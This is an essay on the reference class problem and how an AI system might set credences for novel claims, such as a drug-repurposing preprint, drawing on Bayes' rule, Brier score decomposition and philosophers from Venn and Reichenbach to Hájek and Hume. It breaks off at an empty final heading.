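# How AI Systems Should Choose Reference Classes When Judging Whether New Claims Are Plausible

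## The question, and the probability needed to follow it

The reference class problem is the difficulty of deciding which group of past cases to use when estimating the probability of a new one. Every case belongs to many groups, and the outcome in question may be common in one and rare in another. Insurers, doctors and courts faced this problem long before computers existed, and AI systems face it whenever someone asks them whether an unfamiliar claim is true. A system can start from how often claims of that kind have turned out to be true, or it can reason from the details of the claim itself, and the two approaches may give very different answers.

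Suppose an unknown author posts a preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet, reporting that a common drug halves the risk of a disease. The evidence is a single statistically significant result. A user gives the paper to an AI system and asks whether to believe it. No later trial or review exists, so this is a novel claim, meaning that whoever is judging it has not met it before and cannot treat it as settled either way.

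The claim belongs to several reference classes, which are groups of past cases to compare it with. It is a drug-repurposing claim (an existing drug, a new use), it comes from a preprint with one significant result, and its author has no track record. It also belongs with claims about this disease, claims of halved risks, and claims that users paste into chatbots. Each class has a base rate, the share of its cases that turned out to be true. The base rates may differ, and philosophers still dispute whether any one class is the right one.

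The user needs a credence from the system, which here means the probability that a judge, human or machine, gives to a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that philosophers use the word for a degree of belief. Class-based judgement sets the credence from the base rate of a reference class, so if one in ten such claims holds up, the credence is 10%. Case-specific judgement sets it from the content of the claim and the evidence for it, such as how many patients the study followed and whether the people taking the drug were healthier to begin with. Most judges combine the two. The practical problem is deciding which class to start from, how much weight to give it, and when the details should override it.

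### Bayes' rule and the choice of class

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a starting probability with evidence, and it is simplest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 20% is odds of 1:4. The rule is then a multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A base rate can supply the starting odds, and the details of the case supply the ratio.

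The same detail can define the reference class or serve as evidence about a case within a broader class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calculates the chance that a randomly chosen American, J. Doe, died during 2000. About 2.4 million of 275 million Americans did, or 0.9%. Among those aged 75 or over, the figure was 8.2%. One can reach the higher number by looking up the narrower class or by treating Doe's age as evidence. Of the people who died, 57% were that old, against 5.6% of those who lived, so the odds go up about tenfold. The arithmetic is the same either way, but in practice the numbers come from different places. Mortality offices count deaths by age, but nobody has counted how often false repurposing claims come with a convincing story about mechanism, so a judge has to estimate that ratio from the claim's content.

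Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied Bayes' rule to whole fields of research. Let R be the pre-study odds, the ratio of true to false relationships among all those that a field tests. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect, and α is the probability that it reports an effect where none exists, by convention 0.05. Leaving bias aside for the moment,

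share of positive findings that are true = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

Suppose the power is 0.8 and researchers test 1,000 false hypotheses. At pre-study odds of 1:10, they also test 100 true ones. They detect 80 of these and get 50 false alarms, so 80 of 130 positive findings are true, about 62%. At odds of 1:100, they test only 10 true hypotheses, detect 8, and still get 50 false alarms, so 8 of 58 positive findings are true, about 14%.

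Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out that this is the odds rule with a likelihood ratio of power/α, here 16. Prior odds of 1:10 become 1.6:1, and prior odds of 1:100 become 0.16:1. If the prior odds are below the break-even point of 1:16, the claim is still more likely false than true after a significant result.

The verdict on the preprint therefore depends on the reference class. Suppose, again inventing the figures, that the odds are 1:10 among drugs tested because of laboratory evidence and 1:100 among drug–disease pairs found by trawling medical records. A system that puts the preprint in the first class will call it probably true, and one that puts it in the second will call it probably false, though neither has misread the result. Both classes fit if the author trawled the records and then found supporting laboratory work.

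Ioannidis extended the formula to account for bias and for several teams studying the same question, both of which can considerably change the probability that a positive finding is true. Bias here means the proportion of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers reported as positive. The table applies these extensions, with power 0.8 and α 0.05 throughout.

| Evidence for the claim | Pre-study odds 1:10 | Pre-study odds 1:100 |
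|---|---|---|
| None yet | 9% | 1% |
| One significant result | 62% | 14% |
| One significant result, bias of 10% | 36% | 5% |
| At least one significant result among ten teams | 20% | 2% |
| Two independent significant results | 96% | 72% |

The bottom row shows the effect of a second study. If it does not share the first study's flaws, it multiplies the odds by 16 again, and the two classes that led to different verdicts now lead to the same one. The choice of class therefore matters most when there is little evidence, as is usual for a new claim.

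One of the classes listed earlier, "preprints with one significant result", already includes the significant result in its definition, so its base rate is comparable to the 62% or the 14%, not to the pre-study odds. A system that started from that base rate and then multiplied by 16 would count the result twice. Before using any base rate, a judge has to know which evidence was already used to define the class.

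Critics have objected more to the model's inputs than to its algebra. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a comment also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false claims are more common than many suspect but argued that the model severely understates the evidence that studies provide. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply under the same title, correctly noted that the equations accept any α. The value used matters because a study that kept 80% power at α = 0.005 would have a likelihood ratio of 160, enough to raise prior odds of 1:100 to the same 62% probability. A judge who records only that a result was "significant" discards this difference in evidence.

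Another limit of the model is that it treats hypotheses as simply true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes. The preprint reports that the drug halves the risk. The drug might lower it by only a tenth, in which case the effect is real but the headline claim is still wrong. A 62% credence in "some protective effect" therefore doesn't justify the same credence in the claim the user asked about.

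The formula does not give a value for R. Ioannidis called R characteristic of the field and conceded that researchers must make a rough assumption about its value, with some guidance from the wider field. Researchers can study how often findings in particular fields have proved true, but even a good measurement would not determine which field, or which part of it, the preprint belongs to.

### Scoring a judge

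The Brier score is the usual measure of how good a judge's credences were once the outcomes are known. It is the average squared difference between each credence and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so lower is better. A credence of 70% scores 0.09 if the claim proves true and 0.49 if it proves false.

The score splits into parts that correspond closely to the choice between class and case. Group the claims by the probability that the judge stated. In a given group let p be that probability, q the share of claims that proved true, and w the group's share of all claims. Let b be the overall base rate. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation. Within a group the average squared gap is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over the groups, and measuring each q from the base rate, gives

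Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum is the calibration error. It is zero when 20% of the claims given a probability of 20% prove true, and likewise for every other stated probability. The sum after the minus sign is resolution, which measures how far the judge's probabilities separate groups of claims with different rates of truth. The last term, outcome uncertainty, depends only on the claims, so it is the same for every judge.

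If a judge knows the correct base rate and always states it, all the claims fall into one group, p equals q, and the calibration error is zero. But q also equals b, so resolution is zero too. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, give an example from hockey. Home teams won 53% of National Hockey League games in the 2020–21 season, so a forecaster who said 53% before every game would have been well calibrated but no help to anyone choosing between games. Similarly, a system that answered every question about a preprint with the base rate for preprints would be well calibrated but no help to anyone choosing between preprints.

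This invented example shows what a judge can gain or lose by looking further. Of 100 preprint claims, 20 are true, so the outcome uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| How the judge answers | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every claim | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Base rate of a narrower class: 30% for one half, 10% for the other, both correct | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Reads each paper: 60% for 20 claims (12 true), 10% for 80 claims (8 true) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
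| Same reading and same groups, but answers 100% and 0% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Class-based judgement can have resolution if the judge uses several classes with different base rates, and reading the papers adds more. But the overconfident reader in the bottom row, who extracted as much information as the careful one, does no better than someone who read nothing. In general, a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error (*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, 2013).

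People failed that test on a real task in the experiment reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. They knew that half of the images did, so a constant answer of 50% would have scored 0.25. In the opening phase they classified roughly 70% of the images correctly, so their judgments contained real information about individual images. But they gave extreme probabilities so often that their average calibration error (0.062 to 0.067 across three groups) was larger than their average resolution (0.047 to 0.059). By those averages, they scored slightly worse than the constant answer. One group then practised while seeing the cautious probabilities of an image classifier. In a later test without the classifier, that group's calibration error fell to about 0.04 while its resolution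 barely rose, which was enough to score better than the constant answer. Novices looking at cells are only a loose guide to language models reading preprints, but the same comparison between calibration error and resolution applies to both.

Staying near the base rate helps only to the extent that the judge cannot tell the cases apart. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) shows algebraically that the best possible forecasts vary exactly as much as the outcomes do.

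The Brier score also doesn't account for what the user plans to do. A credence of 10% might be enough to justify mentioning the drug to a doctor, while 60% would not be enough to justify taking it without advice. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* constructs an example in which two judges have equal calibration and equal resolution, but which one is more useful depends on how probable a claim must be before acting on it is worthwhile. One judge gives only the probabilities 0%, 50% and 100%, and the other gives only about 21% and 79%. The first is more useful when action is worthwhile above 25%, and the second when it is worthwhile above 50%. This is a reason for a system to state a credence and not just "believe it" or "don't".

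### One habit, many answers

A doctor who classes every repurposing claim as a long shot will mislead some patients, but other doctors will judge such claims differently. An AI system applies the same habit to everyone who asks. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT. Most of these questions presumably don't involve novel claims, but if one person in a thousand asked about one, that would be 40,000 people a day. A system that started from odds of 1:100 where 1:10 was correct would give all of them a probability of 14% instead of 62%.

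When people pool their judgements, independent errors tend to cancel but shared ones do not, so asking a different model is only a partial remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

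In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to three models, all since superseded, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With that correlation, averaging three equally good models removes about 15% of the variance in their errors, compared with two thirds if the errors were independent. The correlation probably overstates how much bias the models share, because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that nobody could have foreseen shifts every model's error in the same direction. The comparison figure for people, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier work on different questions.

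It is less clear whether such errors spread to the people who consult the models. Spiro detected no effect on forecasters at Metaculus, a prediction platform, after ChatGPT appeared, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Those forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, which the user with the preprint is unlikely to be.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, are less worried about shared algorithms in general. They write mainly about hiring, and observe that human errors are correlated too. They also say that a single system combining diverse algorithms could match or beat a diverse crowd, though they doubt that building one is always practical. They add that a single algorithm may make bias easier to detect and remove. In the preprint's case, this advantage depends on someone comparing the system's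 credences with outcomes for each class of claim, because a system can be well calibrated over all medical claims while giving too little credence to repurposing claims and too much to some other class.

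## Whether any one reference class is the right one

The preprint had pre-study odds of 1:10 in one class and 1:100 in another, and logicians have known about such conflicts since the nineteenth century. In *The Logic of Chance*, Venn (1866) treated probability as concerning series of cases that are irregular individually but regular in bulk. For example, the average length of many lives is almost certain even though nobody can say how long a particular person will live. On this view, a single case has a probability only as a member of a series. But everything belongs to many series at once. Venn wrote that this results in a "two-fold perplexity", which has a mild and an aggravated form. He illustrated it with life insurance and saw no theoretical difficulty in it.

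An insurer with thousands of policies can perhaps also be unconcerned about whether any one reference class is right, because it mainly needs to predict how many policyholders will die, not which ones. But each policyholder cares about their own case, as does a user who wants to know about one preprint.

### Reichenbach's rule

The classic answer, given by the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach in 1949, is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn illustrates this in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* with a neighbour's dachshund called Flint. Someone who knows how often dogs and dachshunds have fleas should use the figure for dachshunds to judge how likely Flint is to have them.

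The rule often gives the right result. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, retell an incident from the memoirs of the historian John Hope Franklin, one of the few black members of a Washington club whose attendants were mostly black. A woman handed Franklin her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most black men at the club were attendants. But every attendant wore a uniform, so the class of black men there without uniforms, which included Franklin, contained no attendants. The woman could have used this narrower class, because she could see that Franklin wasn't wearing a uniform.

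One problem with the rule is that nothing naturally stops the narrowing before the class is down to a single case. Roth and Tolbert imagine an insurer who wants to compare a customer, Alice, only with people identical to her in every way, and finds that there aren't any. If the class includes Alice herself, it has one member and a base rate of either 0% or 100%, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which. Reichenbach's word "reliable" has to stop the narrowing earlier, but it doesn't specify where. If 10% of past claims proved true, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way with 1,000 claims, and about 13 points with 20. Each added feature makes the comparison closer but leaves fewer cases to estimate from, and the rule doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other.

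The other problem arises when classes overlap. Suppose that 60% of small-breed dogs live to twelve and 40% of boarhounds do. A dachshund is both, but some boarhounds are large, and no one has figures for dachshunds. Roth and Tolbert define the problem for individuals as one in which a case belongs to two classes, neither contains the other, their rates differ, and nobody can measure the individual's own probability directly. Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion in such cases and collecting data on the overlap. That is sound advice for a researcher, but a user with a preprint has to decide what to do in the meantime.

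### Alfred at the rodeo

A legal puzzle from 1977 shows the conflict. Bolinger's *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations* gives the basic version, in which 500 people watch an event but only 25 paid, and nobody issued tickets. Alfred was there, so it is 95% likely that he didn't pay. A civil court needs only a balance of probabilities, yet it still seems wrong to fine him.

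That version is about whether one statistic is enough. Bolinger's later version, which Roth and Tolbert quote and add counts to, is about which statistic to use. In it, Alfred is a Canadian and a former Boy Scout.

| Class containing Alfred | Members present | Members who paid | Probability that Alfred did not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 1,000 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10 | 9 | 0.1 |
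| Canadians | 3 | 2 | 0.33 |

Reichenbach's rule eliminates the top row, since both other classes are narrower. It can't choose between 0.1 and 0.33, and combining the two classes doesn't help because Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. A strict judge might also object that three Canadians, and perhaps ten Scouts, are too few to give a reliable rate. A judge who rejected both classes would return to 0.99. So the answer can range from "almost certainly paid" to "almost certainly didn't", depending on what counts as "reliable".

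Roth and Tolbert don't mention that the counts settle whether Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one of them was a Canadian Scout. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout, so he paid. If eleven people had paid, the figures would fit whether or not Alfred was one of them, and the rate for the whole crowd would still round to 0.99. The numbers only happen to settle this case, but a judge who used the rate for a single class would have missed the answer. The sizes of the classes and their overlap can provide information that no single base rate contains.

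### Homogeneous classes

Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, proposed stopping instead at the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no further division changes the rate of the outcome. Americans are not a homogeneous class for predicting death in a given year, because dividing them by age changes the rate.

If homogeneous classes were available, they would end the conflict. Every narrower class inside a homogeneous class would have the same rate, so narrowing would change nothing. And two overlapping homogeneous classes could not have different rates, because the overlap would have to match both rates.

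But as Roth and Tolbert point out, nobody with finite data and computation can find a homogeneous class, or even verify one, because the condition covers every possible way of dividing the class. Twenty yes-or-no features of a claim define more than a million combinations, so 1,000 past claims would leave almost all of them empty. The combinations that do have members will often differ by luck. If 10% of claims are true whatever their features, about 12% of groups of 20 will contain no true claims, and an observer could easily mistake this for a real difference.

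Claims about existing facts have a further problem. The drug either lowers the risk of the disease or it doesn't, and this was so before anyone wrote the preprint. With enough facts about the drug's chemistry and the biology of the disease, a judge could in principle sort repurposing claims into true and false ones. If so, a fully homogeneous class of such claims would contain only true claims or only false ones, and its base rate would be 0% or 100%, as it is for a class containing a single claim. A judge can realistically aim only for a class that it can't split into groups with different base rates using the features it can observe, and which class that is depends on the judge as well as on the claim.

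### Rates as reasons that can be overridden

Henry Kyburg, John Pollock and Paul Thorn have defended a less demanding position. They call the step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member "direct inference", and they treat the frequency as a defeasible reason, which holds unless a better reason overrides it. If 5% of dogs have fleas, that is a reason to assign a 5% probability to a dog named Flint having them. This reason is defeated if the judge justifiably believes that Flint also belongs to a narrower class of dogs with a different rate.

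Put so simply, the rule faces the single-case problem, because the narrowest class always has a rate of 0 or 1 and would defeat every other class. Kyburg addressed this by stating rates as intervals. For the class containing only Flint, the judge knows just that the rate lies from 0 to 1, and an interval that wide defeats nothing. In general, a narrower class defeats a wider one only if the wider class's interval doesn't fit inside the narrower one's. In Thorn's example, a quarter of Californians have a degree, and the rate for southern Californians is between 10% and 40%. Since 25% lies inside that range, the judge can still use that rate for a southern Californian.

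An AI system may know who wrote the preprint, and the class of claims by that author is narrower than the class of repurposing claims. But if the system has no informative rate for the author, knowing the name is no reason to abandon the rate for repurposing claims.

The exact conditions under which one class defeats another are still in dispute. Pollock held that a narrower class defeats a wider one only when the two lead to inconsistent conclusions. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, shows why consistency isn't enough. Suppose one of two classes contains the other, and the rate is at most 60% in one and at least 60% in the other. The two conclusions are consistent, but together they imply a probability of exactly 60%, which neither body of evidence supports. Thorn prefers to use expected frequencies, which are the judge's best estimates of the rates.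 If a class has only one member, its expected frequency is just the judge's credence about that member, so the class adds nothing and does no harm.

Artificial classes are a separate difficulty, which Kyburg noticed in 1961. One example is the class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. Flint belongs to it, it is narrower than "dachshunds", and almost none of its members reached twelve. It meets the formal conditions, but nobody should use it. Anyone can construct such a class for any case, so a critic could put the preprint in a class with every retracted drug paper. Kyburg and Pollock excluded these classes by requiring "projectable" properties, roughly those from which one can generalise, but they did not explain that notion. *Two Problems of Direct Inference* proposes criteria for a relevant statistic to fill the gap.

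Overlapping classes remain the hard case. For Flint's lifespan, with rates of 60% and 40%, Kyburg's later work with Choh Man Teng supports concluding that the probability lies between the two. But as Thorn observes, the rates in two classes place no constraint on the rate in their overlap, so long as neither rate is 0 or 1. The rate for dachshunds, which are both small dogs and boarhounds, might be higher than the rates for both classes or lower than both.

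*A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* goes further and derives a single number. Robert lives in a south-facing flat on the third floor. In his building 60% of residents on the south side own a car, and 40% of those on the third floor do. Form every pair of one south-side resident and one third-floor resident, and keep only the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is among them. With rates r₁ and r₂, the share of these pairs who own cars is

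r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

If each group had 100 people, there would be 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of owners and 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of non-owners, so Thorn gives Robert a probability of 50%. The class of pairs counts as more specific than either original class, so it takes priority over both under the defeat rule. Thorn offers the formula only for cases where no even more specific class has an informative rate.

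The formula amounts to multiplying the odds in the two classes, and its weakness is that it ignores the rate of car ownership in the whole building. Suppose that rate is only 20%, so both of Robert's classes are well above average. If floor and aspect are independent among owners, and also among non-owners, Bayes' rule multiplies the two odds and divides by the odds for the building, which gives 4:1, or 80%. Thorn's formula gives 50%, and it agrees with Bayes' rule only when half the building own cars. The defeat rule sets the building's rate aside because the building is the wider class, but we need that rate to tell whether 40% is high or low.

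The preprint example shows the drawback. Suppose the author found the drug by trawling medical records and then obtained laboratory support, so both sets of odds from the earlier example apply. For the bottom row, suppose also that the odds for repurposing claims as a whole are 1:50. As before, one significant result multiplies the odds by 16.

| How the judge combines odds of 1:10 and 1:100 | Before the result | After the result |
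|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: no conclusion | none | none |
| Kyburg and Teng: the range between them | 1% to 9% | 14% to 62% |
| Thorn: the odds multiplied | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Bayes' rule, with 1:50 for the wider class and independence | 5% | 44% |

Thorn's formula cuts a trawled claim's probability from 1% to 0.1% when we learn that it also has laboratory support. That can't be right if laboratory-supported claims are true more often than repurposing claims in general. The formula treats any rate below 50% as evidence against the claim, but it should compare the rate with that of the wider class. The rule "more specific defeats wider" therefore works well for nested classes but not for combining overlapping ones. The bottom row is also uncertain, because its independence assumption may be false and the 1:50 figure came from another choice of class.

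### Is it only a problem for frequencies?

All of this assumed that probabilities come from frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem also arises if probabilities are something else, such as degrees of belief. He went through the main interpretations of probability one at a time.

The classical view defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, but someone has to decide what the cases are. If a preprint claims that a drug halves a risk, the cases could be "the claim is true" and "the claim is false", which makes the claim's probability a half. They could also be "the drug halves the risk", "it helps less than that", "it does nothing" and "it harms", which makes the probability a quarter. The logical view defines probability as the support that a body of evidence gives to a hypothesis, so the probability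 depends on which evidence is included. Bolinger, summarising Hájek, says that choosing this evidence amounts to selecting a reference class. The propensity view defines probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and on this view there is no number until someone specifies the kind of set-up.

Subjectivists, who identify probability with credence, can do without a reference class if they require only that credences obey the laws of probability. A judge may then give the preprint 5% or 95%, as long as its denial gets the rest. If subjectivists also require credences to match known frequencies, they have to say which class those frequencies come from. Devanesan (2023) makes a similar objection about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*. Jonathan Fuller had proposed reading medical probabilities as credences about individual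 patients, and Devanesan replies that this misidentifies the difficulty, which is deciding what objective considerations should inform the credence.

So each view has versions that face the problem, and Hájek thinks the versions that avoid it don't make clear why anyone should let probability guide their beliefs and actions.

Hájek proposes making conditional probability basic. Textbooks usually define the probability of A given B as the probability of both divided by the probability of B, which presupposes that B has a probability of its own. In his view, "the probability that John Smith lives to 61" is incomplete, like "the distance to Paris" with no starting point, until we add a condition such as "given that he is a consumptive Englishman aged 50." The probabilities from different reference classes then don't conflict, because they are conditional on different things. Hájek thinks this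 dissolves the metaphysical problem of what the true probability is. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains, since John Smith still has to decide which conditional probability to act on.

Thorn objects that writers who call the reference class problem decisive seldom do more than describe it, and that Hájek's doubts about direct inference depend on peculiarities of Reichenbach's version of it. The objection is somewhat persuasive when classes are nested, because Kyburg's intervals give usable answers there. It is much less persuasive when classes overlap, as the preprint's odds showed.

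A Bayesian might say the obvious answer to the remaining problem is to condition on everything you know. For the preprint, this means using the probability that the claim is true given the trawled records, the laboratory work, the unknown author, the single significant result, and whatever else is in the paper. I think the limits of this answer are clearest when you ask where that probability comes from.

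Nobody has counted the claims that share all those features, so the judge has to estimate the figure by starting with the rate in some class that people have counted and adjusting for everything else. The reply settles which probability the judge should want, but it doesn't help the judge choose a starting class.

### Probabilities as outputs of a method

Höltgen (2026) concludes in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". Höltgen treats every probability as the output of a prediction method. The method first reduces a situation to an abstraction, which keeps only some of its features, and then turns the abstraction into a number. For example, Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. Presumably they reduced her to a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the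 rate for such women. Höltgen thinks she could fairly call the risk her own, as long as she understood that it depended on a model.

Hájek's account also needs a small correction, because naming a reference class doesn't by itself determine the number. Two insurers can both class John Smith as a consumptive Englishman of 50 and still give different figures because they use different mortality tables.

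If there is no true probability, we need another way to judge prediction methods. Höltgen judges them by whether they are calibrated on a finite set of cases, meaning that the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so we choose one that we expect to be calibrated on the sets we care about.

A method can predict the correct total number of true claims and still be wrong about groups within that total. In an invented file of 400 past claims, half are repurposing claims, and unknown authors made half of the repurposing claims and half of the others. Repurposing claims were true 10% of the time, and the others 40%. Claims by unknown authors were true 30% of the time, and the rest 20%. A method that goes by topic gives a repurposing claim by an unknown author a 10% chance of being true, while a method that goes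 by source gives it 30%. Both methods correctly predict 100 true claims in the whole file. But the topic method predicts 50 true claims by unknown authors when there were 60, and the source method predicts 50 true repurposing claims when there were 20.

A user who cares about both sets can ask for a method that is calibrated on both. Here are two such methods, with the probability each gives to a claim in each group.

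| Group of 100 claims | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Repurposing, unknown author | 0% | 20% |
| Repurposing, known author | 20% | 0% |
| Other topic, unknown author | 60% | 40% |
| Other topic, known author | 20% | 40% |

Both methods match the rates for both topics and both kinds of author, yet for the preprint one gives 0% and the other 20%. Someone with the file could settle this by counting the true claims in the top row. Roth and Tolbert build on this kind of check to show that two methods cannot keep disagreeing widely across many cases without data revealing an error in at least one of them. If the file has no claims in the top row, or only two or three, counting them won't settle the disagreement.

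Höltgen's denial that there is a single true probability to discover is therefore persuasive. But we still have to choose the sets of cases on which to demand calibration, which is the practical question of choosing a reference class. Höltgen acknowledges that someone choosing a treatment for breast cancer makes too few such choices to count on calibration over them. Höltgen argues that a method's good record gives some reason to trust its next prediction, but that one can really justify only the policy of using the method. This defence suits an AI system that answers thousands of questions better than it suits a person with one preprint, because the system has a policy to justify.

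A language model that weighs the details of a claim without looking up a reference class may still depend on one. Roth and Tolbert argue that training a machine learning model amounts to finding groupings automatically, and that equally accurate neural networks often disagree about the same individuals. Höltgen is less sure that prediction always reduces to grouping, because a weather simulation can be calibrated even if no set of measurements ever occurs twice. But even if a model can produce a credence without a reference class, anyone who wants to test it must still group its predictions into classes and compare them with outcomes.

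### The classes open to the preprint

An AI system can classify the preprint by topic, source, method or form (how the author words and presents the claim). The sentence "this drug halves the risk" doesn't determine which class to use, but a user's description may do so by accident. A user who mentions the laboratory work and leaves out the trawling has put the claim in the more favourable class before the system starts to reason.

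The choice is still not arbitrary. A judge can reject classes assembled to get a particular answer, and can drop a wider class when a narrower one inside it has an informative and different rate. There is better reason to treat some of the remaining classes as relevant than others. Bolinger holds that a judge may match a credence to a class's rate only with some justification for treating that class as the relevant one. In an example Bolinger cites from Sarah Moss, knowing that a tumour's size and shape capture the causes of cancer is enough to make tumours of that size and shape a relevant class.

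The method behind a claim is a useful basis for a reference class because it can help explain why similar claims fail. Trawling data for drug effects, for example, means testing many drug–disease pairs that have no real effect, and some of these produce false alarms. Source and form are class cues, which place a claim in a class without bearing directly on whether it is true. They can still help predict whether it is. But if unknown authors are wrong more often only because their methods are weaker, an AI that has already assessed the methods would count the same weakness twice if it also lowered its credence because the author is unknown.

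Topic also passes the causal test, since the biology of the disease affects how many drugs could work against it. So relevance rules out some reference classes but leaves more than one. With the two sets of odds used here, an honest answer to the user would give the claim a probability of about 14% based on how the author found it and about 62% based on the laboratory support, and would add that nobody has counted how often claims with both features hold up.

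## Whether a claim may be doubted because of its kind

Instead of 14% or 62%, a system might tell the user with the preprint that wonder-drug stories are nearly always false, without going into the details. People dismiss claims this way every day, often sensibly, and philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century about when it is fair. In Bayes' rule, membership of a class can count against a claim by lowering the prior odds, or by lowering the likelihood ratio because evidence of that sort turns up whether or not the claim is true. Many of the disputes come from confusing these two effects.

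### Hume, Price and the lottery

David Hume argued in 1748 that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. He defined a miracle as a violation of a law of nature. In everyone's experience the dead stay dead, while people often lie and make mistakes.

Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, states the rule in symbols. Let m be the probability of the event, and let f be the probability that testimony of this kind is false, whatever it reports. Then a true report of the event has probability m(1 − f), and a false one has probability (1 − m)f. A true report is more likely than a false one only if f is smaller than m.

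Millican gives an example where the rule works. A genetic condition affects one person in a million, and a test for it is right 99.9% of the time. Fred tests positive. If a billion people took the test, it would correctly identify 999 of the 1,000 who have the condition and wrongly flag 999,999 who don't, so the probability that Fred has it is 1 in 1,002. Most people would conclude that he probably has it. Millican credits Hume with anticipating this mistake, which psychologists now call the base rate fallacy: judging how likely something is from the evidence without considering how common it is.

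The minister and philosopher Richard Price replied to Hume that we believe very improbable things on ordinary testimony all the time. He used the example of a lottery, where any particular result is hugely improbable, yet a common report is enough to convince us of it. Earman reprints the dissertation containing this reply in *Hume's Abject Failure*. Price also prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication and wrote about half of it, partly to refute Hume on miracles, according to Stigler (2018) in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*.

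Suppose a lottery has 1,500 tickets and a newspaper misprints the winning number one time in twenty. It reports that number 1,500 won. The prior probability of that was 1 in 1,500, which is lower than the newspaper's error rate, so under Hume's rule we should reject the report. But if another ticket won, the newspaper could have printed any of 1,499 wrong numbers. The probability of its printing this one by mistake is 0.05/1,499, or about 1 in 30,000. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 28,500, and the report raises the odds that number 1,500 won from 1:1,499 to 19:1, a probability of 95%. Fred's test is different because it has only two possible answers, so every error about a healthy person is a false alarm for the condition being tested.

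Price also overreached when he claimed that an honest witness who is wrong one time in ten makes any event 90% probable, however improbable it was before. One of his examples is a black ball drawn in the dark from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. If the witness mistakes each colour for the other one time in ten, true reports of "black" have a probability of 0.01 × 0.9 and false ones 0.99 × 0.1. A report of "black" therefore has about an 8% chance of being true, and Hume's rule gives the right result in this case.

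Price's best observation is that people have a motive to invent surprising stories. This is why we believe someone who tells us that number 1,500 came up first in a lottery, but rightly hesitate if they tell us it was number 1, although the two numbers are equally likely. In the example above, suppose that a fifth of the newspaper's false reports name number 1 because it makes a better story. A report that number 1 won would then have only a 6% probability of being true. The prior is the same as for number 1,500, but the likelihood ratio is much lower.

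Millican repairs Hume's rule along these lines. Testimony can establish a miracle only if the probability of such a report, supposing the miracle didn't happen, is lower than the probability of the miracle itself. The report about number 1,500 passes this test and the report about number 1 fails it. The repaired rule shifts attention to the second half of Hume's essay, which is about why people tell and believe false miracle stories. Earman, a fierce critic of the essay, wants a theory of evidence under which testimony could in principle establish a resurrection or a UFO landing, but most actual reports deserve little credit. A likelihood ratio that depends on how such reports come about can meet both requirements.

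Supporters of Hume sometimes reply that a low prior alone is enough to discredit a witness. Robert Fogelin's example is Henry, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities, until nobody believes him. McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, answers that Henry loses his credibility because of the number of independent stories he tells. If each meeting had a probability of one in 1,000, three together would have a probability of one in a billion, while a man who invents one story can easily invent three.

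Price also saw that a judge can choose the wrong class. John Locke had told of a king of Siam who refused to believe that water in Europe turned solid in the cold. The king had seen water many times, but only in a hot country, and Price argued that such experience is little guide once the circumstances change.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

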